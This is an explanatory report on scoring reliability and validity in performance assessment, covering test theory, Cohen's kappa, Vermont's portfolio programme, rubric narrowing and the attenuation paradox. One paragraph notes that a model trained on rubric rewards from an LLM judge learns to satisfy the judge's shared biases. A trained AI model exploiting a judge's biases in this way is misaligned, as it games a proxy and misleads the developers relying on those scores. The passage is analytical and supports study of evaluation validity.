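# Scoring Reliability and Validity in Performance Assessment

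## What reliability and validity mean when performances are scored

Performance assessment means judging people or systems by work they produce or actions they carry out, such as an essay, a portfolio or an interview with a patient. A machine can mark a multiple-choice test from a key, but a performance needs a grader to read or watch it and give it a score. Graders often disagree, and researchers in educational measurement have studied that disagreement since the nineteenth century. They discuss it mostly in terms of reliability, which is how consistent the scores are, and validity, which is whether the scores support the conclusions people draw from them.

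Suppose two experienced teachers separately score the same school essay on a six-point scale, and one gives it a 5 and the other a 3. We can conclude little from the scores alone. One teacher may have read the essay late at night, or may mark everybody harshly. Or both may have read it well but weighed its original argument and careless paragraphs differently. Averaging the scores gives a good summary only under some of these explanations. Two matching 4s would not be conclusive either, since both teachers might have overrated the essay for the same reason, such as its length.

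Gaps of this size are ordinary. According to *Statistical Investigations*, an account of Francis Galton's work, two independent examiners who marked English essays by nineteen boys differed on average by 16.7% of the maximum mark. In *Problems in Probabilities* (August 1890), the economist Edgeworth compared the marks that two examiners had given to the same 400 English compositions. The typical gap, calculated as the square root of the average squared difference, was 67 marks, and the average mark was 227. Among the subjects he examined, the gap was smallest for high-school papers in geometry and history, at 15% of the average mark. One of his correspondents, Mrs Bryant of the North London Collegiate School, marked forty geometry papers twice, some weeks apart, and her two sets of marks differed by 12%. Forty papers are a small sample, but they suggest that much of the gap between two examiners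 would also appear if one examiner marked the papers twice.

### The construct and the rubric

A construct is the quality that a tester wants a score to represent, such as writing ability or clinical competence. The same essay can be evidence of several constructs: how well the student writes, how much history she knows, how well she reasons. Whether a test counts as a performance assessment therefore depends on the skill being tested. Under the definition in ETS's *Glossary of Standardized Testing Terms*, a pencil-and-paper test qualifies only if people can show the skill, in a real-world context, with pencil and paper. An essay can therefore be a performance assessment of writing but not of laboratory technique, which the student can only describe on paper. Linn, Baker and Dunbar, in *Complex, Performance-Based Assessment*, explain the appeal of such tasks in a similar way: schools value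 essay writing in its own right, whereas a multiple-choice question about grammar matters only as an indicator of something else.

A rubric is a written set of criteria, often with descriptions of performance levels, that graders use to score a performance. In holistic scoring, the grader gives one score for the whole performance. In analytic scoring, the grader scores each criterion separately, and the testers usually combine these scores into a total.

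On an analytic rubric, the two teachers above might both give the essay a 6 for argument and a 2 for organisation. Their scores would then match because whoever wrote the rubric had already decided how much each quality counts, even though the teachers would still disagree about that weighting. Scoring qualities separately also does not guarantee that raters judge them separately. ETS describes a "halo effect", in which raters give a person similar ratings on every quality and miss that people are often strong on one and weak on another.

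### Observed score, true score and error

The standard way to think about inconsistent scores is classical test theory, which splits each observed score $X$ into a true score $T$ and an error $E$:

$$X = T + E$$

Edgeworth took the idea from astronomers, who treated each measurement of a planet's position as the true position plus a random error. For examinations, he defined the "true mark" as the mean of the marks that an indefinite number of equally competent examiners would give. Later theorists generalized this definition, making the true score the expected value of the observed score over repetitions of the procedure, and the error the difference between the observed and true scores.

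Astronomers assumed that errors average out to zero around the planet's real position, and that assumption could be false. Classical test theory defines the true score as the average over repeated measurements, so errors average zero by definition and no set of marks could contradict the model. These repetitions are partly imaginary, since a person who sits the same test twice remembers it. In the theory's textbook illustration, an experimenter repeatedly asks a Mr Brown the same question and washes his brain in between. Repetition is easier in essay grading, because a second grader can mark the same essay without having seen the first mark.

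Reliability is then the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from variance in true scores:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(T)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)}$$

Reliability depends on who takes the test as well as who marks it. If true scores in a mixed group have a variance of 4 and errors have a variance of 1, reliability is 0.8. If the same graders score a class of very similar students, whose true scores have a variance of 1, reliability drops to 0.5 even though the error variance is unchanged.

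The term "true score" is misleading because it means the average that the procedure would give, and that average can be wrong. Two small experiments by Edgeworth illustrate this. He asked people to guess his weight, and the 96 guesses averaged 10 stone 11 pounds, which was correct. He also asked how many five-pound notes weigh as much as a gold sovereign. The middle of the eighty answers was 50, but the right number is 6. More answers would have given him a steadier average that was still far above 6. We can check guesses about weight with scales, but no comparable instrument exists for essays.

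The same thing can happen inside a panel of graders. Suppose that all of them, without noticing, give extra credit for length. Write $Q$ for the quality that the testers care about and $B$ for the credit that every grader gives for length:

$$X = Q + B + E, \qquad T = Q + B$$

The true score includes the shared bias. Let quality $Q$ and shared bias $B$ each have a variance of 4, let $E$ have a variance of 2, and let the three be uncorrelated. Reliability is then 8/10, or 0.8, which many testers would accept, but quality accounts for only 40% of the variance in scores. Averaging over more independent graders reduces $E$, which measurement theorists call random error, because $E$ is unrelated to the features of the work. Averaging doesn't reduce $B$, a systematic error that recurs whenever the work has a certain feature.

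What $E$ includes depends on what the tester counts as a repetition. If the same harsh grader marks the essay every time, her harshness is part of the essay's true score, but if each repetition uses a new grader from a pool, her harshness is error. Inter-rater reliability, the consistency with which different graders score the same performances, covers only the second kind of repetition. It does not account for a student who would have written a much better essay on another topic or another day. Generalizability theory, an extension of the classical model, estimates these sources of error separately, so a testing programme can see whether extra graders or extra tasks would reduce error more.

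### Raw agreement, correlation and agreement beyond chance

Researchers report inter-rater reliability with several statistics that measure different things. Raw agreement is the share of performances to which two graders give the same score. Correlation measures whether the graders put the performances in the same order, with similar spacing, and is unaffected by a constant difference between their scores. The *Assessment Glossary* of the American National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) reserves the term "inter-rater reliability" for consistency in rank order and has a separate entry for agreement. Many authors use the term less carefully, so it helps to check which statistic supports a claim that graders were "reliable".

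Raw agreement has a well-known weakness, which is that graders can reach a high figure by luck. Take two graders who each pass 90% of the work at random, without reading it. Both pass a given piece with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so they agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each grader kept the same pass rate but scored at random. Kappa is 1 when graders agree perfectly. For the two graders who do not read, $p_o$ and $p_e$ are both 0.82, so kappa is 0.

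The correction for chance agreement makes kappa sensitive to how common each verdict is. Two graders who agree on 90% of the work get a kappa of 0.8 if each passes half of it, but only about 0.44 if each passes 90%, because they would then agree on 82% by chance. Both figures are correct, but kappas are hard to compare across tasks with very different pass rates.

Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of graders, to incomplete data and to scales on which some disagreements are worse than others:

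$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between scores of the same performance, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between scores drawn from the whole pool, regardless of which performance they belong to. On a numerical scale, researchers usually measure disagreement as the squared difference between two scores.

The statistics can give opposite results for the same pair of graders. Suppose grader A gives five essays the scores 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and grader B gives the same essays 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The table compares this case with the two graders who pass 90% of a large number of pieces at random.

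| Statistic | B always one point below A | Both pass 90% at random |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0% | 82% |
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.19 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared differences) | 0.80 | 0 |

Kappa is below zero in the first case because its basic form penalizes a one-point gap as much as a four-point gap. Weighted versions penalize smaller gaps less.

The right measure of reliability depends on the decision being made. If the best essays win prizes and each grader marks every essay, a uniformly harsh grader does not change who wins. Edgeworth found that one of his two examiners of English composition marked about 20 points higher than the other. Because a constant difference does not affect the candidates' order, he removed it, and the typical gap between the examiners' marks fell only from 67 to 64. Nearly all of their disagreement was therefore about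 which compositions were better, rather than how generously to mark. With a fixed pass mark, however, the 20-point difference would determine whether some candidates passed.

These statistics use only the graders' scores, so the graders who all reward length would do well on every one of them.

### Validity and its two threats

Early definitions treated validity as a property of the test, which was valid if it measured what its makers said it measured. A later, statistical definition came from the psychologist J. P. Guilford, who wrote in 1946 that "a test is valid for anything with which it correlates" (quoted in *Validity*, Bandalos, 2018). But most constructs have no gold standard to correlate a test with, and the measures used for comparison, such as a supervisor's ratings of job performance, needed validating themselves.

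The modern view of validity owes most to the psychologist Samuel Messick, who wrote in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is "not a property of the test or assessment as such" but of what the scores mean and the actions people take based on that meaning. AERA's *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing* (2014), the joint guidelines of three American professional bodies, define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of scores for a proposed use. Each use must be justified separately, since essay scores might be good evidence for placing a student in a writing course but poor evidence for judging her teacher. Bandalos notes that no definition satisfies everyone. Some theorists want a narrower definition that requires the attribute itself to cause the differences in scores, and Messick's inclusion of the social consequences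 of testing remains contentious. This report uses the definition in the *Standards*.

Messick names two major threats to validity and says both operate in every assessment. The first is construct underrepresentation, where the assessment leaves out part of the construct, as when a score for "writing ability" reflects only grammar and paragraphing. The second is construct-irrelevant variance, or differences in scores that come from something other than the construct. For example, needlessly difficult prose in a science test lowers the scores of poor readers who know the science, and a famous passage in a reading test raises the scores of pupils who already know it. Graders can also add irrelevant variance, as when they give an essay a higher mark for content because the handwriting is neat.

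Messick describes this second threat as "excess reliable variance". Graders can consistently reward the same irrelevant quality, like length in the example above, and that consistency raises the reliability coefficient. Underrepresentation is even harder to detect from the scores, because a quality that no grader scores produces no disagreement or variance.

Whether a source of variance is irrelevant depends on the construct, and people argue about constructs. Messick gives the example of skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but part of "mathematical power", the broader goal that American mathematics teachers had adopted. The usual selling points of performance assessment, authenticity and directness, are also claims about the construct, and they need evidence. In *The Interplay of Evidence and Consequences in the Validation of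 Performance Assessments*, Messick treats "authenticity" as a promise that the assessment leaves out little of the construct and "directness" as a promise that it adds little that is irrelevant.

Validity depends partly on reliability, because random error limits what anyone can infer from a score, but people disagree about which should take priority. Linn and colleagues complained that reliability "has too often been overemphasized at the expense of validity", while others regard agreement between graders as the first requirement of a scoring scheme.

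That dispute now bears on artificial intelligence, because developers use large language models (LLMs) to grade text. A rubric reward is a training signal computed from such an LLM judge's verdicts on the criteria of a rubric, and it trains a second model to write what the judge scores highly. The second model therefore also learns to satisfy any bias that the judge applies consistently. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) observe that research on LLM judges has concentrated on their consistency and left their validity relatively unexplored.

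## The case for putting agreement first

People who put agreement between graders first usually begin with fairness. Suppose two candidates for a professional licence write equally good essays, but one passes and the other fails because different graders read them. The candidate who failed could have done nothing to prevent it. Linn and colleagues accept this argument even though they think testers have overemphasized reliability. They cite the assessment researcher Stiggins, who wrote that ratings should depend on what the examinee can do and not on "the perceptions and biases of the persons evaluating the performance".

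Disagreement between graders also limits what we can learn from a score. If another grader would have given a different mark, the mark partly reflects the grader, and an employer who sees only the mark cannot separate the grader's influence from the quality of the work. This is true whatever the examiners want to measure. Koretz, Stecher and colleagues (1993) reason in *Can Portfolios Assess Student Performance and Influence Instruction?* that when two graders disagree about a portfolio, at least one of them has judged it inaccurately. That follows only if each portfolio has one correct score, which critics of putting agreement first deny.

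Random error can mislead people who compare groups, even though it doesn't favour any group. It widens the spread of scores, which makes a fixed gap between two groups look smaller relative to that spread. When California added a performance section to its bar examination in 1984, the difference in pass rates between White and minority candidates did not shrink. Linn and colleagues report Stephen Klein's finding that, after an adjustment for the less reliable grading of the performance section, the racial gap would be wider there than on the multiple-choice section.

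How closely graders need to agree depends on how the score is used. A teacher who misjudges one draft can correct herself the following week, so Davey, Ferrara and colleagues do not think classroom feedback needs high reliability (*Psychometric Considerations for the Next Generation of Performance Assessment*, 2015). For important decisions about individuals, Koretz and colleagues use a reliability benchmark of 0.90.

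### The square-root ceiling

A score with a lot of random error cannot correlate strongly with anything else, and we can work out the limit. Let $Y$ be something that the score ought to track, such as the quality of a person's later work. As before, the observed score $X$ is a true score $T$ plus an error $E$. Random error has no relationship with $Y$, so the covariance of $X$ and $Y$, which measures how far they vary together, comes entirely from the true score:

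$$\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y) = \operatorname{Cov}(T,Y) + \operatorname{Cov}(E,Y) = \operatorname{Cov}(T,Y)$$

A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations. Writing $\sigma$ for a standard deviation and $\rho$ for a correlation, we get

$$\rho_{XY} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(T,Y)}{\sigma_X \sigma_Y} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(T,Y)}{\sigma_T \sigma_Y} \cdot \frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_X} = \rho_{TY}\sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

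The last step works because the square root of the reliability, $\operatorname{Var}(T)/\operatorname{Var}(X)$, is $\sigma_T/\sigma_X$. Since the correlation $\rho_{TY}$ cannot exceed 1, $\rho_{XY}$ is at most the square root of the reliability. This ceiling is 0.71 when the reliability is 0.50, and 0.59 when it is 0.35. The derivation fails if the errors in $X$ and $Y$ have a common source, for example if one tired grader scores both on the same evening.

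Researchers estimate what a correlation would be if both measures were free of random error by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. This correction for attenuation becomes less trustworthy when reliability is low. When Koretz and colleagues applied it to the correlations between different writing criteria, most of the corrected values exceeded 1.00, which is impossible for a correlation.

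A higher ceiling on validity does not guarantee higher validity. The panel from the previous section whose members all give extra credit for length has a reliability of 0.80 and therefore a ceiling of 0.89, but its scores correlate only 0.63 with quality. Suppose a second panel ignores length but is less consistent, with a variance of 4 for quality and 4 for random error. Its reliability is only 0.50, but its scores correlate 0.71 with quality, which is as high as its ceiling allows. An advocate of agreement can accept this and still point out that the second panel's validity cannot improve until it reduces its random error.

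### A candidate near the pass mark

For an individual candidate, the standard error of measurement is easier to interpret than a correlation. It is the typical size of the error in one person's score, in the same units as the score:

$$\text{SEM} = \sigma_X\sqrt{1 - \text{reliability}}$$

Suppose examination marks have a standard deviation of 10, the pass mark is 60, and one grader marks each script with a reliability of 0.50. The standard error is then 7.1 marks. If errors follow a bell curve, a candidate whose true score is 65 has a 24% chance of failing, and a candidate whose true score is 55 has the same chance of passing. The usual 95% interval around an observed mark of 65 runs from 51 to 79.

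A test can have a high reliability coefficient and still put many people on the wrong side of a cut-off score. Sijtsma (2009), in *Correcting Fallacies in Validity, Reliability, and Classification*, makes this point about psychological tests of around ten items, which can have surprisingly high reliability if the items are well chosen. He concludes that important decisions require long tests. By that standard, a single essay is a very short test, even if many people grade it.

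### Averaging several graders

One remedy is to average several graders who work independently. The true score is the same for all of them, while the variance of the error in the average falls to $\operatorname{Var}(E)/k$ for $k$ graders. Substituting this into the definition of reliability gives the Spearman–Brown formula, in which $\rho$ is now the reliability of a single grader and $\rho_k$ that of the average:

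$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

The table applies it to the examination above, with a candidate whose true score is five marks above the pass mark.

| Graders | Reliability | Ceiling on correlations | Standard error (marks) | Chance of wrongly failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 7.1 | 24% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 5.0 | 16% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 3.5 | 8% |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 2.4 | 2% |

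The second grader improves reliability the most, and reaching 0.90 takes nine graders. Reliability in operational scoring is often lower. *Reliability of Reading of the College Board English Composition Test, December 1963* (Coffman, McConville and Myers, 1964) examines a test in which 145 readers graded 20-minute essays by about 80,000 candidates. In a sample of 125 papers, reliability averaged 0.41 for a single reading and was 0.577 for the sum of two, close to the 0.58 that the formula gives.

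### The standard tools

Testing programmes also try to make graders more consistent with one another, usually starting with training in which graders learn the rubric and practise on sample work. But bad training can do harm. In Vermont, many writing teachers reportedly learned that coming within one point of another grader was "close enough" on a four-point scale, according to Koretz, McCaffrey and colleagues (1993), in *The Reliability of Scores From the 1992 Vermont Portfolio Assessment Program*. Two people picking scores at random from such a scale, with every score equally likely, would come that close 62.5% of the time.

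Anchor papers, or benchmarks, are pieces of work that experts have already scored. Graders compare new work with them so that a 3 means roughly the same thing to everyone. Anchors work best when all candidates do the same task, because they can then be answers to that task. But the anchor scores are themselves judgments. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘Leading the Nation’--Where?*, a teacher complained that Vermont's teachers disagreed with the experts' benchmark scores more often than they agreed, that the experts commonly disagreed with each other, and that nobody could say which scores were right.

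In double marking, a second grader scores the work without seeing the first score. The programme can then average the two scores and estimate reliability, which is impossible if only one person grades each piece. Adjudication resolves the largest gaps between scores. Stecher's *Portfolio Assessment and Education Reform* describes Pittsburgh's portfolio programme, in which two judges rated each portfolio on six-point scales. If their scores were within a point of each other, the programme added them. Otherwise, a third judge arbitrated.

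Finally, supervisors monitor graders during scoring because consistency can slip. On the last day of the College Board reading, the reliability of a single reading fell to 0.26. Coffman and colleagues thought the readers had probably relaxed as they neared the end of a demanding week.

### Vermont's portfolios

Vermont was the first American state to build its statewide assessment around portfolios, collections of students' classroom work. It wanted data for comparing schools and a way to encourage better teaching. After a pilot year, it introduced the programme across the state in 1991–92, for writing and mathematics in the fourth and eighth grades (roughly ages nine and thirteen). RAND, an American research organisation, evaluated the results.

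For the writing portfolio, each student chose a best piece and added several others, such as a story and a response to a book. The student's own teacher scored the best piece, and then the rest as a set, using a four-point scale for each of five criteria: purpose, organisation, details, voice, and usage and grammar. A second teacher, who did not see the first scores, regraded a sample of 1,903 fourth-grade and 750 eighth-grade portfolios. In mathematics, volunteer teachers scored five to seven best pieces per student on seven criteria, so each portfolio needed between 35 and 49 scores.

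The graders agreed poorly. For single scores, the correlations between two graders ranged from 0.28 to 0.57, with averages between 0.34 and 0.43 depending on the grade and subject. Those averages imply validity ceilings of only 0.58 to 0.66. Adding up all the scores in a portfolio raised the correlations to between 0.49 and 0.60. Raw agreement was high in places, mostly by chance. On one eighth-grade mathematics criterion, graders gave the same score to 86% of pieces, but chance alone would have produced 81% because nearly every piece got a 1.

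In fourth-grade writing, the scores that one grader gave the same piece on two different criteria correlated at 0.57, while the scores that two graders gave it on the same criterion correlated at only 0.34. This looks like the halo effect, with each grader forming a different general impression of the portfolio, so scoring five separate criteria added little information. Favouritism does not explain the disagreement, since teachers scored their own students' writing at most 0.04 points higher, on average, than the other graders did.

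Vermont students also answered a standard essay question, which graders scored on the same five criteria. The graders' correlations on single criteria averaged 0.75 in fourth grade, roughly double the portfolio figures, and 0.67 in eighth. The rubric alone therefore cannot explain the low agreement on portfolios. A likely cause is that portfolio graders had to compare a poem by one child with a book response by another. But a private contractor hired and managed the essay graders, while the portfolio graders were classroom teachers, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from the tasks and how much from the training.

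These correlations limited what the state could publish. Koretz, the lead evaluator, told Rothman (1992) that the scores were "essentially meaningless" at these levels of reliability. Statewide averages were still usable, because errors largely cancel out over thousands of students. The average for mathematical representation in fourth grade was 2.3, with a margin of error of about 0.05. The state could not report averages for individual schools, mainly because many Vermont schools are small.

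Vermont also had to withhold the share of students at each score level, the figures it had most wanted to publish. Unlike an average, these shares do not become accurate with more students, because random error spreads scores out and puts too many students at the extremes. On one fourth-grade mathematics criterion, 17% of students received a 2, but Koretz and colleagues estimated that the true share was about 8%. They advised against publishing either figure, since the estimate rested on risky assumptions. Education Week (1993) reported that Vermont would use more conventional tests for some of its comparisons between schools, which dismayed teachers.

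For 1992–93 the state brought all the official scoring to one site, over five days in June. Twice a day, graders scored pieces that already had agreed scores and discussed where they differed, as Koretz, Klein and colleagues (1993) describe in *The Reliability of Vermont Portfolio Scores in the 1992-93 School Year*. Stecher gives the correlations between two graders' total scores over four years:

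| | 1991–92 | 1992–93 | 1993–94 | 1994–95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, grade 4 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Writing, grade 8 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Mathematics, grade 4 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Mathematics, grade 8 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

Vermont's scoring reliability improved a great deal in mathematics but much less in writing. The state had changed several things at once, so the figures cannot be used to tell which change helped. Vermont had originally planned to report a separate score for each criterion, but even after the improvement those scores were not reliable enough, so it reported only totals.

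A small regrading exercise in 1993 suggests that some of the remaining disagreement was systematic. Graders rescored portfolios they had scored two days earlier, without seeing their old scores. In eighth-grade mathematics, their two sets of total scores correlated 0.92, compared with 0.79 between different graders. If tiredness or carelessness had caused all the disagreement, graders would have agreed with themselves no more than with each other. Koretz, Stecher and colleagues (1994), in *The Evolution of a Portfolio Program*, took the result to mean that graders had consistent views of their own about quality, and that more training might bring those views closer together.

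By 1996, about 90% of Vermont's 371 schools were using portfolios, but an official told Education Week (1996) that the state was trying to stop using the scores to compare schools. Sources disagree about whether the programme then ended. The National Academies' *Innovative Assessment* says it ended in the late 1990s, mainly because of the quality of the scores, while Stecher reports that portfolios were still part of the state system in 2000, with a smaller role. RAND's *The Vermont Portfolio Assessment Program* (1995) judged that the programme had largely failed to provide high-quality data about students but had shown promising effects on teaching.

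### What agreement cannot establish

RAND's evaluators never treated agreement as sufficient, since graders might all be rewarding neatness. In their report on 1992–93, Koretz and colleagues called reliable scoring "only the first step" toward validity, and the mathematics portfolios show why. In 1993, eighth-grade total scores correlated 0.31 with the state's mathematics test and 0.35 and 0.38 with two parts of its writing test, after a correction for disagreement between graders. Graders had come to agree fairly well on scores that tracked mathematics no better than writing. This doesn't prove that the scores were invalid, since the portfolios were supposed to capture problem solving and communication that existing tests measured badly, but greater agreement had not made it clear what the scores measured.

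The position also doesn't require a tighter rubric, because a programme can raise reliability by paying for more graders. In Vermont this would have been expensive. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a reliability of 0.45 would rise to 0.62 with two graders and 0.71 with three. For a fourth-grader's score on one mathematics criterion, Koretz and colleagues estimated only 0.56 and 0.61. Their estimates were lower because they also considered whether the score would hold up if the student had submitted different pieces of work, and students did much better on some pieces than on others. Extra graders cannot average out that variation. On the evaluators' figures, even an unlimited number of graders would leave the reliability of a seven-piece portfolio at about 0.77.

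Adding pieces to each portfolio would make total scores more reliable, but it would also add grading. To reach a reliability of even 0.85, each portfolio would have needed more than 25 pieces with at least two graders for each, which would have taken over three hours of grading per student. Vermont was already paying at least $13 to score a portfolio, more than twice the usual cost of scoring a multiple-choice test. Changing the tasks and the rubric is cheaper. For the writing programme, the evaluators suggested narrower, more conventional types of assignment and simpler rubrics that might differ by genre.

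## The argument that raising agreement can narrow what is measured

Narrower assignments and simpler rubrics would probably have made Vermont's graders agree more. Many scholars of writing object that such changes also alter what the scores measure, because an easy way to make graders agree is to have them judge less. These scholars also care about fairness but doubt that agreement ensures it. Huot (2002), in *Toward a New Theory of Writing Assessment*, imagines testers who grade essays by counting the words. Two careful people will always get the same number, but hardly anyone would call this a fair evaluation of writing. Huot accepts that consistency is part of fairness but argues that we also have to know what the graders are judging.

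The educator Grant Wiggins had made a similar complaint in a 1994 article, "The Constant Danger of Sacrificing Validity to Reliability". Broad (2003), in *To Tell the Truth*, quotes his charge that in performance tests of writing "we sacrifice insight for efficiency; we sacrifice authenticity for ease of scoring". Almost all the rubrics Wiggins had seen rewarded writers more for following rules about writing than for the power and insight of their words.

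### How a scoring scheme gets narrower

Suppose a committee drafts a rubric that covers organisation, spelling and originality. In a trial, graders agree well about organisation and spelling but poorly about originality. The committee could pay for more graders, or have the graders discuss examples until they share a view of originality. Dropping originality is cheaper than either and improves agreement at once, but the new scores will not show that the assessment has stopped measuring it.

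Broad traces the standard writing rubric to a choice of this kind. In 1961 Diederich, French and Carlton, researchers at ETS, had 53 readers from six fields grade 300 student papers on a nine-point scale, without a common standard. The median correlation between readers was 0.31, and every paper received at least five different grades. The researchers sorted the readers' comments into 55 categories under seven headings, then used factor analysis, which finds measures that vary together, to arrive at five factors: ideas, form, flavour, mechanics and wording. According to Broad, nearly every large-scale writing assessment since then has used some version of that list. In *What We Really Value*, he studied how teachers judged student work in one university writing programme that had no rubric, and identified 89 distinct criteria, far more than would fit on a usable scoring guide.

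Huot doubts that the 1961 readers were bound to disagree so much, because they did not know where the papers came from or why they were grading them. If he is right, telling graders more about the setting might raise agreement without removing any criteria.

A committee that keeps a contested quality may still redefine it as something graders can count. In a later dialogue on Authentic Education's website, Wiggins describes a rubric for short stories that covers only spelling and grammar. Its scores would be highly reliable because errors are easy to count, but they would be poor evidence of who can write a good story. He also warns against rubrics that reward the number of facts or footnotes, since a paper with few footnotes is worse only if its sources are less appropriate or illuminating.

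Huot finds a milder version of this narrowing in Engelhard, Gordon and Gabrielson's (1992) study of writing by 127,756 eighth-grade students. Three of the study's five scores were for sentence formation, usage and mechanics, while content and organisation shared one. Huot thinks a grammar test with a question or two about thesis statements might have produced similar findings more cheaply. He does not show that anyone chose the criteria because graders agreed on them, so his example is evidence that narrow rubrics exist but not of what causes them.

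Training can narrow the scoring further, because graders learn to disregard whatever the rubric omits. Huot quotes Bunch and Scherich, who worked for a testing company, as saying that their readers accept that they will "score essays according to someone else's standards". The company, which scored three million student essays a year, judged its readers by whether they matched a board's scores on anchor papers. A reader who saw merit that the board had missed in an essay would have to learn to give it the board's lower score.

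It is unclear how often training narrows graders' judgments. Huot and Pula interviewed graders who were scoring essays to place students in writing courses, and the graders said they had relied less on the rubric than on whether they could teach the student. Broad thinks rubrics fail whether or not graders follow them. Graders who follow the rubric judge students by different standards from the ones the students' teachers used in class, and if graders don't follow it, the rubric misinforms everybody about how the grading works. But a rubric that graders ignore does not narrow their judgments, so the argument about narrowing applies only if training gets graders to follow the rubric.

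Scoring can also change what students learn. Wiggins writes that "tests themselves teach", and students who know that originality earns no marks have less reason to work on it. Huot complains that Koretz, in a 1993 talk on the validity of Vermont's portfolios, left effects on teaching out of the discussion because they would "muddy the water". RAND did study those effects but reported them separately from the quality of the scores.

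### A broad rubric and a narrow one

Agreement can rise while validity falls. Suppose, for example, that an essay's quality, $Q$, is the sum of two unrelated traits, organisation ($A$) and originality ($B$). Each trait has a variance of 1, so quality has a variance of 2.

Under a broad rubric, graders score both traits. Originality is hard to judge, so the error variance is 2. Quality contributes another 2, giving the scores a total variance of 4. Reliability is therefore 0.50, and the correlation between scores and quality is its square root, 0.71.

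A narrow rubric asks only about organisation, and the error variance falls to 0.25. Reliability rises to 1/1.25, or 0.80. Since the score $X$ is now $A$ plus a small error, its correlation with quality is

$$\rho_{XQ} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(A,\,A+B)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(X)\operatorname{Var}(Q)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1.25 \times 2}} = 0.63$$

A testing programme that looked only at reliability would choose the narrow rubric, which is worse at identifying good essays. The table also shows the results of averaging four independent graders' scores under each rubric.

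| Rubric | Graders | Error variance | Reliability | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Narrow | 1 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Broad | 4 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Narrow | 4 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

Four graders using the broad rubric are exactly as reliable as one grader using the narrow rubric, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts, but their scores correlate 0.89 with quality. The narrow rubric's lower correlation therefore comes from leaving out originality, not from its higher reliability. Even if extra graders removed all the error from the narrow rubric's scores, those scores would correlate only 0.71 with quality, no better than a single grader's scores on the broad rubric.

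The example favours the critics because it assumes that organisation and originality are unrelated. Students who write well in one respect often write well in others, so a score for organisation can also indicate originality. If the two traits correlate at 0.5 and the error variances stay the same, scores from either rubric correlate at 0.77 with quality when there is one grader. If the traits correlate more strongly, the narrow rubric is better. A tester therefore needs to know how strongly the omitted trait correlates with the scored one, which agreement statistics don't measure.

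The correlation between the traits may also weaken once the rubric is in use. If students respond by practising organisation and neglecting originality, a score for one becomes weaker evidence of the other. A trial held before students knew the rubric would not show this.

### The attenuation paradox

Psychometricians discovered in the 1940s that greater reliability can reduce validity even when a test covers only one trait. Engelhard (1993), in *What is The Attenuation Paradox?*, credits Gulliksen with recognising the problem in 1945. Jane Loevinger gave it its name in 1954. (This is the same Engelhard whose study of eighth-grade writing Huot criticised.)

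Suppose a test has ten equally difficult questions, and the score is the number of right answers. Each question is an imperfect indicator of whether a person's ability is above a certain level. If the test's makers removed all error from the questions, everybody above that level would get all ten right and everybody below it would get all ten wrong, so the only possible scores would be 0 and 10. The test would be perfectly reliable but couldn't separate an outstanding student from one who is barely above the level.

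Tucker analysed this case in 1946 with a model in which ability follows a bell curve. If half the group passes each question, scores on the perfect questions correlate 0.80 with ability. Ten weaker questions with the same pass rate, which correlate 0.33 with one another, have a reliability of 0.83, but their total correlates 0.89 with ability. Middling students get some of the weaker questions right and others wrong, so the total shows roughly how far they are from the level the questions test.

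This is consistent with the square-root ceiling from the previous section. Improving the questions raises the ceiling from 0.91 to 1.00, but it also changes the true score, which becomes all-or-nothing and follows ability less closely.

Lord (1954), in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, replied that the ordinary correlation coefficient is unsuitable here and should be replaced by one suited to curved relationships. With that correction the paradox still occurs, but over a smaller range of cases. Lord thought that people greatly overestimated how often it arises in real achievement and aptitude tests. He also regarded any single validity figure for a whole group as an average of very different things, and preferred to ask how well a test discriminates for a particular decision about a particular person. If the only decision is whether someone is above the level,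 the all-or-nothing test is ideal. Tucker concluded that "it is safer for the reliabilities to be too high", as quoted in Engelhard's *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox*, and did not advise test makers to seek out unreliable questions.

The attenuation paradox concerns the questions in a test, so it supports the argument about graders only by analogy. The closest parallel is a panel whose members each pass or fail an essay by the same standard, with the number of passes as the score. If the members always agree, the score shows only whether the essay met the standard, whereas a split vote would show that it was borderline. Graders who use a six-point scale would lose much less information by agreeing. The paradox also comes from coarse scores, while the narrow rubric's problem comes from leaving out a trait.

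Questionnaires are a closer match to the two-trait example. *To Check or Not to Check?* (2023) rejects the rule that a questionnaire must be shown to be reliable before it can be valid, and argues that reliability and validity often conflict when a questionnaire covers several facets with different reliabilities. *Testing and Validating Green Dental Laboratory ‘Knowledge, Attitude, and Practice’ (KAP) Scale* (2026) provides a recent example, from a questionnaire on dental technicians' attitudes to environmentally friendly work. The developers removed four reverse-worded items because they correlated at most 0.44 with the rest of the attitude scale, while the other items correlated above 0.8. They attributed the low correlations to the wording, which is a reasonable ground for removing an item. But these were the items about the cost and practical burden of green practice, so the questionnaire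 no longer covered that part of the subject.

### A writing test in Western Australia

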